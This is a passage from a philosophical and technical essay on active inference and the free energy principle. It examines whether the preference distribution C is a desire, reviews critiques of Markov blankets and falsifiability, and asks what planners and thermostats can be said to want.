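Junker and colleagues base their argument on what C does. The agent chooses between plans by predicting what each would bring about and comparing this with C, much as a chess player compares the positions a move could lead to with the kind of position she wants. C is also independent of what the agent believes about its surroundings. The agent stores those beliefs in tables A and B and updates them as it explores, while C stays the same.

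In their example, an agent prefers seeing red to seeing blue. At first it does not know what colour each part of its world is. It explores, finds only blue, and correctly concludes that it lives in a blue world, but it still prefers red. Its belief and its desire therefore differ, as the Humean theory allows.

Some invented numbers show how this affects its choices. Suppose C gives red 0.9 and blue 0.1. The agent knows that every room it has visited is blue, and it comes to a new door with a 0.2 chance of red behind it. If it sees colours perfectly and we leave curiosity aside, its score is just the risk:

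- Stay in a blue room: ln(1/0.1) = 2.30
- Go through the door: 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) = 1.36

The agent goes through the door but still puts the chance of red at 0.2, so its preference has not made it optimistic. An agent driven by an optimistic prior would have to predict red so strongly that it misjudged the colour of the walls around it.

C's persistence is not enough to make it a desire, since Fred's belief that it will not rain also persists despite the evidence. C's role as a benchmark matters more, because it means C directly influences which plan the agent chooses without changing what the agent expects from each plan.

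The separation also depends on how the modeller builds the agent. In Kaplan and Friston's maze, the subject's preferences change when it learns that a square is closed. A Humean can accept this, because wanting to reach a square on the way to the target is an instrumental desire, which depends on beliefs about the route. Parr and Friston's generalised free energy is a harder case because it puts the preferences into the model of the world, where they change what the agent expects to happen. Junker and colleagues' argument therefore applies less easily to it.

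### Desires in everyday psychology

In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs, desires and intentions. Smith and colleagues argue that active inference is compatible with this practice, although its equations have no term called "desire". In their view, models of motor control need no desires, but models of decisions contain terms for both what an agent desires and how strongly.

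In *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain*, Dewhurst distinguished folk psychology as a theory of states, such as believing or wanting that something is so, from the broader ways people talk about minds. He argued that predictive processing is compatible with folk psychology in this broader sense.

Smith and colleagues simulated an agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons. They argue that active inference can make everyday descriptions more precise by separating the drive for information from the drive for reward. Suppose one agent knows there is food outside the room and none inside. If its preference distribution, C, gives food a probability of 0.8, leaving is worth 1.39 nats more than staying. Another agent has flat preferences but does not know which of two equally likely scenes is outside. Leaving gives it ln 2, or 0.69, nats of information. Both agents leave, but the curious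 one has no reason to leave again once it has seen the scene.

The curious agent is a problem for identifying desire with C. Its C is flat, yet in ordinary terms it wants to know what is outside. Junker and colleagues describe the uncertainty part of the score as depending on beliefs about how informative a plan would be. But on a Humean view, such a belief motivates only an agent that values information. Expected free energy builds this value into the scoring rule, so C contains the agent's desires for particular outcomes but not its desire to learn.

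It also matters which quantity represents the strength of a desire. *Born to act* (Krupnik, 2025) reports that Smith and colleagues represent it by a precision parameter. In the two-lever example with 0.8 on food, raising the precision of policies, γ, makes the rat more likely to choose the unfamiliar lever, which it expects to bring less food. Doubling β, which sharpens C, makes the rat favour the known lever. A rat that wants food more should favour the lever it expects to bring more food, so the sharpness of C is the better measure of how much it wants food. γ measures how firmly the rat follows its overall ranking of policies.

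Junker and colleagues say their argument goes beyond consistency with everyday descriptions. They are interested in the role desire plays in philosophical and scientific theories of action, and in how agents learn what to value. Smith and colleagues need only find something in the model that corresponds to desire, whereas Junker and colleagues also require it to change independently of the agent's beliefs.

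### Calling a preference a belief

Parr, Pezzulo and Friston's textbook describes a preference for a course of action as a belief about what the agent will do and encounter. If this is right, the preference distribution C is a prediction, and the red-preferring agent does not really want red.

Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" in this literature means any probability distribution. Whether such a distribution has the direction of fit of a belief or a desire depends on how the agent uses it. Anscombe's shopping list and the detective's record could contain the same words and still have different functions.

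Friston, Salvatori and colleagues write in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023) that terms such as "belief" have precise but narrow mathematical meanings in their work. They leave open whether the same treatment could cover beliefs in the ordinary sense.

The two-lever example shows how a preference differs from a belief. When C's probability for food rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the rat switches to the known lever, but it still expects food from the unfamiliar lever with probability 0.6. The rat would now hold inconsistent beliefs if C were a belief about how often food arrives, but if C is a preference, the rat has only come to want food more.

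The textbook's description is still partly right, because an active inference agent also assigns probabilities to its own policies. An agent that strongly prefers food expects to press a lever that brings it. But this expectation depends on the preference, so if C changed to favour water, the agent would come to expect to go for water instead. Similarly, someone who wants coffee can predict that they will make some and still want it.

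### Preferences learned by counting

The reply works as long as C does not simply follow what the agent observes. In most models the modeller fixes C, but in one proposal the agent learns its preferences by counting. Each time it observes an outcome, it adds to that outcome's count, and each outcome's probability in C is proportional to its count. Agents learn tables A and B in the same way.

Suppose the red-preferring agent starts with counts of 9 for red and 1 for blue, then sees blue 890 times and never sees red. C now gives red only 9/900, or 0.01, so the agent has come to prefer blue. At the new door, staying now scores 0.01 and going through scores 0.43. The agent stays because the lower score is better.

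Junker and colleagues cite simulations by Sajid and colleagues in which agents learned preferences this way in the frozen lake. An agent that fell into the hole stayed there for the rest of the episode, so its count for that outcome kept rising. Some agents came to prefer the hole and others the frisbee, depending on where they had been ending up. When agents learned their preferences while also learning about the lake, they explored at first, but after five trials they went straight to the hole. Sajid and colleagues do not regard this as a failure, since they count an agent as successful if it settles into consistent behavior.

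In a follow-up study, *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) found similar behaviour in more complex settings. They first trained agents to model their surroundings, then froze the model and let only the agents' preferences change. On a fixed 16×16 grid, agents that learned preferences over states kept to a small area. They explored more when the map changed every 20 steps, but when it changed at every step, they again went straight to one of two preferred places.

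In a three-dimensional room whose floor kept changing, the agents came to prefer looking at the grey walls. If they started next to a wall, they stayed there. This is close to the dark room problem, except that the agents learned to prefer the dull view. Sajid and colleagues accept that a designer who uses this method gives up control over the agents' goals, and they advise against it where that control matters.

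Junker and colleagues imagine the same rule at work in an Italian village with one restaurant. A visitor orders at random, happens to have spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that they are someone who enjoys spaghetti, and eats it happily for the rest of their life. But real people can tell from one bite that they dislike something, and can tire of a dish they have eaten many times.

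Proponents therefore face a dilemma. If the same rule updates both the preference distribution, C, and the agent's beliefs on the same evidence, the two will converge, and the agent will want whatever it expects. If C changes in some other way, the theory has a separate process for learning values, as a Humean would expect.

A slower learning rate for C only delays the convergence. If each sighting added 0.001 to a count instead of 1, the agent would still assign red a probability of 0.83 after seeing blue 890 times, but that probability would fall to 0.01 after 890,000.

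Junker and colleagues conclude that learning values requires a rule that is not Bayesian. This may be too strong, because the evidence the rule uses matters more than whether it is Bayesian. An agent could use Bayes' rule to learn which dishes it enjoys, with its own pleasure as the evidence, and it could learn a lot from one bite. But the agent would still have to prefer pleasure, and it would not get that preference from counting the meals it has eaten.

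Learning preferences by counting how often outcomes occur may suit some goals better than others. *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors* (2025) proposes that infants' reaching for a stimulus could come from a learned model of their own sensory experience, without external reward. Familiarity is a plausible guide to how one's body should normally feel, but a poor guide to whether falling into a hole is good.

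### Urgency, feeling and the body

Even if C is not a belief, it might lack too many features of desire to count as one. A hungry person prefers eating to not eating, but hunger also feels urgent, draws attention to food and grows as the body runs short of energy. C is a list of numbers that represents only the preference.

Kiverstein and colleagues' account includes these features. It is "ecological-enactive", meaning it explains the mind through a living body's interactions with its surroundings. Feelings help the agent make sense of its situation in light of the predictions it prioritizes, called first priors, and adjust how much precision it gives to predictions about the results of acting. A desiring agent therefore experiences its surroundings as inviting some actions more than others. A hungry person walking down a street, for example, might be drawn to the bakery and barely notice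 the bookshop.

Krupnik treats feeling as part of what makes something a desire. He uses "motivation" for whatever drives any behaviour and "desire" only for the motivation behind conscious, deliberate decisions that involve feeling. An agent can pursue a preferred state just by predicting it and choosing the plan with the lowest expected free energy, which Krupnik does not think requires desire. Habitual behaviour can also achieve a goal without desire.

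Krupnik links desire to the ability to hold back an action. A bacterium's receptors signal directly to the motor that moves it, so it responds to chemicals automatically. A honeybee can watch another bee's dance to learn where food is, and wait until the dance ends before leaving. He argues that this "deferred action" gives more complex animals time to become aware of their own states. "Raw desire" is at the top of his hierarchy and includes a preference for continuing to exist as the particular agent one is. Feelings about how things are going then raise or lower the precision of particular plans.

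Unlike Junker and colleagues, Krupnik thinks the theory does not need a strict division between belief and desire, because he describes desire itself as a kind of inference. He accepts the awkward consequence that people with depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder in some sense desire their condition, despite the suffering it causes, although this is far from what people ordinarily mean by "desire".

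Whether the preference distribution, C, counts as a desire depends partly on the definition of desire. A working agent with C has desires if a desire is a disposition to act in ways one believes will bring something about, but C is not enough if desire requires pleasure or felt urgency. Junker and colleagues use a broad notion that runs from basic drives to judgements that something is good, and they say that the Humean theory does not depend on any particular theory of desire. Yon and colleagues allow desire-like states to be unconscious.

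A modeller can reproduce some of hunger's effects without settling this question. If β rises as blood sugar falls, the preference distribution C becomes sharper and the agent gives more weight to food relative to information. This ties the preference to the body and makes it more pressing, in that it outweighs other considerations more often, but it does not show that the agent feels anything.

### From wanting to intending

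People can want many things at once, but an intention settles what they will do. Someone may be drawn to spending the summer in Greece and also to spending it in Norway. Once they intend to go to Norway, they stop comparing the two and start looking at flights. Some philosophers also think that intentions let people act against their strongest desire. The agent that refused the cake, however, acted on its stronger preference, which was for keeping to its diet rather than for sweetness.

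Friston, Salvatori and colleagues propose a formal version of intention. Alongside C, which applies to observations along the whole path, they give the agent a second prior, *h*, over the hidden state it will finally reach. The agent works backwards from the intended state to find which states could still lead there in time, and heavily penalizes actions that lead anywhere else. It then uses expected free energy to choose among the remaining actions.

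Suppose four rooms stand in a row, with a cupboard off room 2. A rat in room 2 intends to reach room 4. Room 3 is one move from room 4 and room 2 is two moves away, so the rat must go to room 3 next. It couldn't reach room 4 from room 1 or the cupboard in the time left, so it can rule out both without scoring every route through them.

Friston and colleagues tested this in three tasks:

- In a simplified version of the video game Pong, missing the ball produced random signals. An agent without intended states learned to avoid this unpredictable outcome, and returned the ball up to seven times in a row on a small court. On a wider, shorter court it managed at most four. An agent with the intention of hitting the ball played the harder game fluently after about three minutes of simulated time.
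- In a maze, the agent intended to reach a target and preferred white squares to black ones. With a weak preference, it took a short cut across a black square. With a strong one, it went round, taking about 20 steps.
- In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves rearranging balls on three towers, agents that looked only one step ahead tried 100 problems. The agent with an intended arrangement solved all of them. The agent with only preferences solved none that needed five or more moves.

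The maze shows most clearly what *h* adds. The agent had the same intended destination on both runs, and changing its preferences affected only how it got there. The first Pong agent, by contrast, had no goal of hitting the ball, although an observer might have said that it wanted to. It acted to avoid ambiguity, and that tendency again comes from the scoring rule, not from C.

Friston and colleagues use "sentient" and "intentional" in a technical sense. They call the first Pong agent's behaviour sentient because it depends on a model of the consequences of action, and they call behaviour intentional only if it aims at a hidden end state. They say a baby could not act intentionally by this definition, because it lacks a precise enough model. They set out to explain how brain cells in a dish came to play Pong, and concluded that the cells' behaviour was sentient but not intentional. The abstract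 of the later journal version, *Active Inference and Intentional Behavior*, describes the cells more cautiously, as changing their activity in a way that improved play.

Junker and colleagues doubt that a prior over hidden states differs enough from a belief or a desire to function as an intention. In Friston and colleagues' model, *h* does play part of that role, since it rules out options and organises the steps that remain. But an agent also has to form an intention and keep it. The modeller usually supplies *h*, and the simulations do not show an agent weighing its preferences, settling on one goal and then sticking to it when another becomes slightly more attractive. If the agent has several intended states, the program picks the nearest, a rule that cannot decide between two equally near states.

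*h* also looks much like a hard goal over states. Unlike C, it applies to the end of the path and allows no compromise, but an agent could want to be somewhere in that way without having decided to go there.

Another option is to identify an intention with the policy the agent selects. Intentions would then reduce to beliefs and desires, because the agent selects a policy by combining predictions with preferences. Sinhababu could accept this, since he thinks beliefs and desires can explain everything about intentions, but those who think intentions are a separate kind of state could not. They could also object that a standard active inference agent scores its policies again after every step, so it isn't committed to the policy it has just selected.

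### Fewer kinds of state or a fuller account of agency

Junker and colleagues conclude that proponents have to choose between parsimony and universality. A theory with only predictions and precision needs very few kinds of mental state, but it cannot easily explain how people learn new values, choose between equally good options or resist a cake they want. A theory that scores plans against preferences can explain more, but it contains desires, probably needs a separate way to learn them, and may need intentions as well. It is also less distinctive, because reinforcement learning and Bayesian decision theory already separate values from probabilities.

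Active inference keeps some of its simplicity on the second option because beliefs and preferences are both probability distributions. The agent can therefore compare food and information in the same units, as the rat does when it chooses between the levers. This simplifies the mathematics, but the rat still needs one distribution for what it expects and another for what it wants.

The second option also supports the claim that active inference gives desire an exact form. A 1.39-nat preference for food has definite consequences for the rat's behavior, including how much food it will give up to learn something. The theory does not provide a reason for the number to be 1.39 rather than twice that. The counting rule is meant to derive preferences from experience alone, but it can produce agents that seek out holes.

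## Whether the theory explains behaviour or redescribes it

A 1.39-nat preference for food does not explain why the rat tries the unfamiliar lever unless we have evidence for that number besides the choice itself. If the modeller picks the number after watching the rat, the theory may just restate what the rat did. Critics have raised this kind of objection to the free energy principle, to active inference models in general, and to particular models whose numbers a researcher has adjusted to fit data. These are easy to confuse, but a flaw in one may not affect the others.

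### From persistence to inference

The case for the free energy principle begins with systems that last. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) considers a system that has settled into a steady pattern, visiting some states often and others rarely. Each state has a long-run probability, and the rarely visited states are surprising. The system's average motion splits into a part that leads towards less surprising states and a part that circulates among equally probable ones.

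Suppose an animal's temperature varies around 37°C with a variance of 0.25, and drifts back by a tenth of the remaining gap per minute. At 38°C, it falls at 0.1°C per minute. The surprise of a temperature *x* is (*x* − 37)²/0.5 plus a constant. The slope of this curve at 38°C is 4, so the temperature moves down the curve at 0.025 times the slope. The same calculation works for a cold mug of tea whose temperature fluctuates around that of the room. So far, "avoiding surprise" means only that a system tends to return to its usual state.

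Turning this into inference requires a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Once you know the state of the blanket, learning the state of the inside gives you no further information about the outside. The blanket consists of sensory states, which the inside does not directly influence, and active states, which the outside does not directly influence.

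In the box with the food hopper, the light separates the hopper from the rat. The hopper is full with probability 0.75 when the light is on and 0.04 when it is off. If the rat pricks up its ears whenever the light comes on, each position of its ears corresponds to a probability distribution over the hopper's contents. Friston and colleagues treat internal states like these as encoding beliefs about the outside world. They argue that such states change, on average, in a direction that lowers surprise, which one can read as Bayesian inference. According to *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), the dynamics of a system that keeps its structure "can be modeled as if" they minimise variational free energy.

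A system can be described as if it were performing inference when it isn't. The plastic casing of the bulb warms when the light is on, so its temperature corresponds to the same probabilities as the rat's ears, but nobody would conclude that the casing works out whether the hopper is full. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) makes the general point that surprise can equal an optimised free energy without any physical system performing Bayesian inference.

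Williams (2021), in *Is the brain an organ for free energy minimisation?*, argues that proponents use "minimise free energy" in two senses when they claim both that every self-organising system must do it and that this tells us how the brain works. In the first claim it means that a system returns to its usual states, and in the second that neurons compute prediction errors. The brain may well compute prediction errors, but the fact that it returns to its usual states gives no reason to think so.

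### Where a system ends

The argument also assumes that a Markov blanket marks a real boundary. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues distinguish two ideas that share the name. "Pearl blankets", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, are features of a scientist's statistical model. "Friston blankets" are supposed to be boundaries in the world, such as the edge of an organism. Pearl blankets have proved useful in statistics, but this does not show that Friston blankets exist.

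Bruineberg and colleagues' main example is Friston's 2013 simulation of a "primordial soup", in which particles push and pull on each other over short distances. Friston labelled the eight most densely connected particles "internal" and traced which others influenced them, were influenced by them, or influenced the same particles they did. These others, called the Markov blanket, formed a ring that looked like a cell membrane. But Friston had to choose how many particles to count as internal, and he used only the electrochemical forces, leaving out the Newtonian ones. Bruineberg and colleagues show that labelling a different part of a network "internal" produces a different blanket, so the method cannot determine where a system ends.

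The rat's box has the same problem. The hopper affects the light, the light affects the rat's eye, and the eye affects its brain. The light separates the hopper from the eye, and the eye separates the light from the brain, so both are Markov blankets. Choosing the eye as the rat's boundary requires already knowing what a rat is.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that drawing conclusions about the world from a modelling tool is dangerous, but argue that the two readings lie on a continuum. Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Ian Robertson deny that mismatches with real systems are a good reason to treat the principle as a mere instrument. Neither reply shows how to find the boundary without making modelling choices.

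### The disputed derivation

Even if a system has a boundary, the mathematical argument might fail. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) checks the 2013 version of the argument. That version defines a blanket as separating an inside and an outside that do not directly influence each other, whereas later versions require the two to be statistically independent given the blanket. The paper proves that neither condition implies the other.

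They also give a counterexample to the central step, the claim that one can rewrite the system's motion as a descent on free energy with beliefs that depend only on the internal states. If the beliefs may also depend on the blanket, the claim is true but trivial, because one can define the "beliefs" to be the correct Bayesian answer.

Friston and colleagues reply that some of these observations are correct but that none undermines the principle. They say it applies only when the blanket arises from sparse coupling, meaning that no state depends on all the others, so the counterexamples fall outside its scope. They admit that early versions did not make this condition explicit.

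Given that reply, it matters how many systems the theory covers. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) examined the simplest systems that could qualify, in which the parts affect each other weakly and linearly. Only a very narrow range of these systems met the required conditions, and in those the agent and its surroundings affect each other symmetrically. Living things and their surroundings usually don't affect each other symmetrically.

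Aguilera and colleagues found another problem, which would remain even if the conditions held. The principle describes an average over many possible histories, but what a system does next depends on its own history. They compare this to the claim that a population's actions maximise reproductive success on average, which is little help in predicting what one animal will do. In their simulations, even very small random disturbances added up until the average description no longer resembled the system's behaviour. In one case, a system spiralled in towards a resting point while the average description showed it moving away.

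Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, respond that Aguilera and colleagues misinterpret surprise and free energy, especially where each reaches its minimum. They also credit the critique with improving the field's understanding of how far the principle applies. *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022) suggests that blankets may generally follow from sparse coupling in systems spread out in space, where each part affects only its neighbours. This might cover a simple cell, but it is less clear that it covers a brain, in which long fibres connect distant regions.

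### A principle to use, not to test

Defenders can accept much of this criticism and still say that it applies the wrong standard. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) present the principle as a mathematical statement that provides tools for writing theories of particular systems. On this view, the principle should be judged by the theories it helps people write. Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, argues that favourable and unfavourable assessments of the principle have both been largely mistaken, and turns instead to what philosophers have learned about scientific models. *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory*, by contrast, calls the principle unscientific, arguing that it avoids falsification and presents a tautology as an insight.

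A recent exchange shows how close the two sides can be. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, a comment on Michael Kirchhoff's 2025 book *The Idealized Mind*, Friston says that an astronomer can describe the moon's path exactly by treating the moon as a sphere, although someone landing there would need to know about the craters. He says that inference can likewise be an exact description of neural activity at a suitable scale. Kirchhoff, in *Response to Karl Friston*, replies that the description of the moon is exact only in a theoretical vacuum. He compares the principle to Galileo's law that a ball rolling down one side of a bowl reaches the same height on the other. The law holds in an idealised model but not for real balls, which meet friction, and Kirchhoff does not think this discredits it.

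But Galileo's law predicts how a real ball will behave as friction decreases, and it is harder to say what the free energy principle predicts about a rat. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, finds no fixed set of distinctive claims, because the predictions change with the assumptions that researchers add. If they leave out action and don't restrict the approximate beliefs, the theory makes exactly the same predictions as any Bayesian theory of the brain. Predictive coding, in which one brain area sends predictions to another and receives errors in return, follows only if they also assume a hierarchical model, beliefs shaped like independent bell curves, a particular approximation to free energy and a particular way of minimising it.

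Gershman does not think this variety is necessarily bad, as long as researchers can check the assumptions in each case. But it is hard to know which assumption to credit or blame for a result. If predictive coding turned out to be wrong, the fault might lie with the assumption of bell curves and not with the idea that the brain is Bayesian. Steven Byrnes makes a similar distinction in his blog post *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*. The hypothesis that one system in the mammalian brain processes its inputs by approximate Bayesian inference is substantive because it could be false, and Byrnes has no objection to free energy calculations that follow from it.

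Defending the principle as a tool therefore works, but it means accepting that the principle's generality does not make a model any more likely to be right. Biehl and colleagues point out that their criticisms do not affect models that simply assume an agent minimises free energy. A model of the rat that makes this assumption would be equally good or bad if nobody had derived the principle. Aguilera and colleagues add that such models still get much of their intellectual and rhetorical support from the principle.

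### How to reproduce any choice

Active inference models need support from data. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) calls active inference falsifiable, whereas critics usually complain that the free energy principle is too general. Whether active inference is falsifiable depends on how freely the modeller can choose C, the preference distribution.

Suppose that a rat makes a single choice, each option leads to one outcome for certain, and the rat can see what it gets. There is then no ambiguity, and the expected free energy of an option is just −ln C(*o*), where *o* is its outcome. Putting this into the softmax rule gives

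$$P(o) \propto \exp(\gamma \ln C(o)) = C(o)^{\gamma}$$

Now let *f*(*o*) be how often the rat actually chose each outcome. The modeller can set

$$C(o) \propto f(o)^{1/\gamma} \quad\text{so that}\quad P(o) \propto \big(f(o)^{1/\gamma}\big)^{\gamma} = f(o)$$

The model now matches the rat's choices exactly, whatever they were. Suppose the rat chose food 60% of the time, water 30% and sawdust 10%. Each row of this table reproduces those figures:

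| Precision γ | C for food | C for water | C for sawdust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

We cannot determine from the data whether the rat has a strong preference that it follows loosely or a weaker one that it follows closely. If it had mostly chosen sawdust, the same procedure would have assigned it a preference for sawdust. Because the model can fit any pattern of choices in this setting, a perfect fit is not evidence for it.

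Explanations by reward have the same weakness. A softmax rule based on reward makes the probability of each option proportional to exp(β*r*), and setting *r* to ln *f*(*o*)/β again matches any choices. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* gives the general form of this rule, the Boltzmann distribution from physics, which turns any set of "energies" into probabilities. Gershman also notes that one can always write utilities as log probabilities. Sajid and colleagues see explanations by reward as circular, but since both theories have this problem, it is a reason to be careful with both rather than to switch between them.

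A habit table makes the model harder to refute. If two levers both always bring food, the model above must predict that the rat presses each half the time, so a rat that pressed the left one 80% of the time would refute it. But a modeller who can also choose the habit table E, the prior over policies, can set the left lever's probability to 0.8 and recover the perfect fit.

### Choosing the beliefs as well

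So far the modeller has known what the rat believes. The complete class theorem covers the case where the values are fixed and the modeller can choose the beliefs. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. The statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s that, under certain conditions, every admissible rule is optimal for some prior belief or is a limit of such rules.

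The unfamiliar lever gives food with probability either 0.9 or 0.3, and the familiar lever gives food with probability 0.7. On its last press, a rat that wants only food should try the unfamiliar lever if it thinks the chance that the probability is 0.9 exceeds 2/3. So if the rat chooses the unfamiliar lever, its choice is consistent both with the rat being curious and putting that chance at 1/2, and with it having no curiosity and putting the chance at 3/4.

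The theorem does exclude some behaviour. If a rat wants food, taking a lever with a known 20% chance of food over one with a known 70% chance is not the best choice under any belief. But if the modeller can also choose the rat's preferences, C, they can explain the same choice by assuming that the rat prefers not to be fed.

Economists face a similar problem when they infer what people want from what they choose, a method called revealed preference. Their theory still rules out some behaviour because it requires the choices to be consistent. If someone always chooses food over water, water over sawdust and sawdust over food, no single ranking can explain all three choices.

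### When a preference can turn out to be wrong

Active inference gains content in the same way if C and γ stay fixed from one choice to the next. If the rat chooses food over water twice as often as the reverse, and water over sawdust three times as often as the reverse, the model must predict that it will choose food over sawdust six times as often, or 86% of the time. With ten options, the model has only nine adjustable numbers, because its predictions depend only on γ times the differences in ln C. Those nine numbers must fit the choice rates for 45 pairs, so the model could easily fail.

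Changing what the actions do is an even better test. Suppose a lever brings food, a chain brings water, and the rat presses the lever 80% of the time. A model that gives food 0.8 in C fits this behaviour as well as one that has no preference between food and water but gives the lever 0.8 in E. If the experimenter swaps what the lever and the chain deliver, and the rat knows this, the model with the preference for food predicts that the rat will press the lever 20% of the time, while the one with the habit still predicts 80%.

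Researchers can also measure preferences separately, for example by asking people to rate the outcomes beforehand, or by using how long a rat has gone without eating to predict how strongly it will prefer food. Linguists have had a similar argument about surprisal theory, according to which people read less predictable words more slowly. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) objects that the probabilities are a free parameter. The theory failed to predict how much people slow down at sentences that mislead them about their grammar, but researchers can make it fit by training the language model that supplies the probabilities on the reading times themselves.

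The linguistics paper proposes a remedy that would also suit C. A general statement about forces can't be tested until someone specifies the forces independently, as the law of gravitation does. Such laws come from a small family, and physicists fix them in advance and test them on phenomena they did not use to fit them. For reading, limits on memory could provide the independent specification. The paper warns that naming these limits only after a prediction has failed would bring the tautology back. Adding a new preference to C each time a rat does something unexpected would have the same effect.

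Finally, one can look for C inside the agent. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* distinguishes "as if" interpretations, which use the mathematics only to describe behaviour, from mechanistic ones, in which the agent actually carries out some of the calculations. If a mechanistic interpretation is right, something in the rat's brain should store its preferences, and altering it should change what the rat pursues without changing what it expects each lever to do. Bruineberg and colleagues cite a 2019 study that took this approach to vision. It chose between several models of how people look around a scene by using both eye movements and magnetic recordings of brain activity, so a model that predicted the eye movements could still fail to predict the recordings.

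Most fitted models neither fit behaviour perfectly nor put the theory to a severe test. They usually have only a few adjustable parameters, so they can fail to match the data. The active inference model of the two-step task, for example, could not reproduce players' tendency to repeat rewarded choices. That failure counts against the particular model, but it supports active inference as a scientific approach by showing that its models can be wrong.

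### Predicting food and valuing food

Even if a model of the rat passes such tests, someone could still say that the rat pressed the lever because it valued food, and it is unclear what "because it predicted food" adds. When outcomes are certain, ln C is value plus a constant, so the two descriptions lead to the same predictions. Gershman calls planning as inference "a notational variant of Bayesian decision theory" when utilities and log probabilities match.

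What an agent predicts and what it values need not match if "predicted" has its ordinary meaning. Gershman gives the example of someone born into poverty, who may think it very probable that they will lack basic goods but not want this. Models with optimistic priors use predictions in something like the ordinary sense, so in them "predicted" means more than "valued". The newer models, which keep preferences (C) separate from perception, lose this difference.

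Active inference models add a value for information, measured in the same units as preferences. As Gershman points out, a reward maximiser also seeks information when it will be useful later, so seeking information does not by itself distinguish the theory. The distinctive claim is that an agent will give up preferred outcomes for information in proportion to how much it expects to change its beliefs, whether or not it can use what it learns.

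This claim has numerical consequences. Suppose experimenters give a rat one press at a time, and each row of the table is a separate experiment:

| Familiar lever | Other lever | Rat chooses the familiar lever |
|---|---|---|
| Food 70% of the time | Also familiar, food 60% of the time | 80% (observed) |
| Food 70% of the time | Unfamiliar, food 90% or 30% of the time | 34% (observed) |
| Food 70% of the time | Unfamiliar, food 80% or 40% of the time | 63% (predicted) |

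The rat considers both possibilities for each unfamiliar lever equally likely, so it expects that lever to give food 60% of the time in every row. The two invented observations are enough to determine that γ is 10 and that C assigns 0.8 to food. In the last row, pressing the unfamiliar lever would teach the rat less (0.086 nats instead of 0.205), and the model predicts that the rat will be correspondingly less interested in it. The explanation that the rat values food and is sometimes curious would fit almost any figure in that row.

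The modeller used the first two rows to set the exchange rate between food and information, so those rows cannot test it. The test is whether the same rate works for a new source of information. Giving each kind of information its own adjustable weight, as Zhang and colleagues did for the apple game, weakens this test. A decision theorist could make the same predictions as active inference by adding the same bonus for information to a utility function. But they would have to adopt its claim about what information is worth, and that claim could be false. A rat that valued information only as a way to get food would not favour the unfamiliar lever in the second row, where the rat has just one press.

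## What a machine with preferred predictions can be said to want

The equations of active inference apply to both robots and rats, and they allow two opposite conclusions about what a robot wants. On the deflationary reading, wanting is only prediction plus action, so either the robot and the rat both want things in this thin sense or neither wants anything. On the vindicating reading, the preference distribution C gives desire an exact form. An engineer can read the table that specifies C in the robot, but we have to infer the rat's preferences from its choices, which many different preferences could explain.

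Some machine learning researchers use "preference" in a sense that doesn't imply desire. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) studies language models, which produce text by assigning a probability to each possible next piece. When asked for a number between 1 and 30, a model may favour 17, although any number in the range would be a valid answer. The paper uses "preference" to mean how a model spreads its probability over such equally valid answers. This definition is convenient for measurement, but under it a die loaded to land on six would also have a preference.

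### From thermostats to planners

The case for treating C as a desire rests on how an agent uses it, and it suggests four questions to ask about a machine:

- Does the machine store the preference apart from its beliefs?
- Does the preference survive evidence that the world does not match it?
- Does the machine use the preference to rank plans?
- Can the preference change while the beliefs stay the same?

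A thermostat is a surprisingly good candidate for a machine that wants something. Suppose its dial is set to 20°C and its sensor reads 18°C, so it turns on the heater. The dial and the sensor are separate, so a cold room does not turn the dial down, and someone can turn the dial without affecting the sensor. But a thermostat does not compare plans. If an electrician connects it to the air conditioner by mistake, it will cool a cold room further, whereas a planner that learned of the mistake would switch the air conditioner off.

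One could still describe the thermostat as keeping its readings unsurprising. *The two conceptions of Active Inference*, a forum post, distinguishes active inference as a theory of agency from active inference as an architecture, and argues that people often confuse the two. A thermostat might fit the theory of agency if described loosely enough, but it lacks the architecture because it doesn't model what its actions do or score policies.

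The standard active inference planner, like the agent that preferred red in a blue world, passes all four tests. Some variants fail, such as an agent that learns its preferences (C) by counting what it observes, because contrary evidence soon changes them.

An amortised policy network, which returns an action without planning, may be a weaker case of wanting than the thermostat. The hungry rat's trained policy stores only a 0.95 probability of pressing the lever, with no separate record of how much the rat likes food, and it stays the same until someone retrains it. If the network takes a goal as an input, we can change the goal without retraining, within the range of goals the network trained on.

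| | Stored apart from beliefs | Survives contrary evidence | Ranks plans | Changes independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Active inference planner with fixed C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trained policy, goal not an input | No | Until retraining | No | No |
| Trained policy, goal an input | Yes | Yes | No | Within limits |

The planner differs from everything else in the table because it ranks plans. Ranking plans is also what makes a preference useful for predicting what a machine will do in a new situation, such as after the electrician's mistake.

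### Fine-tuning as inference

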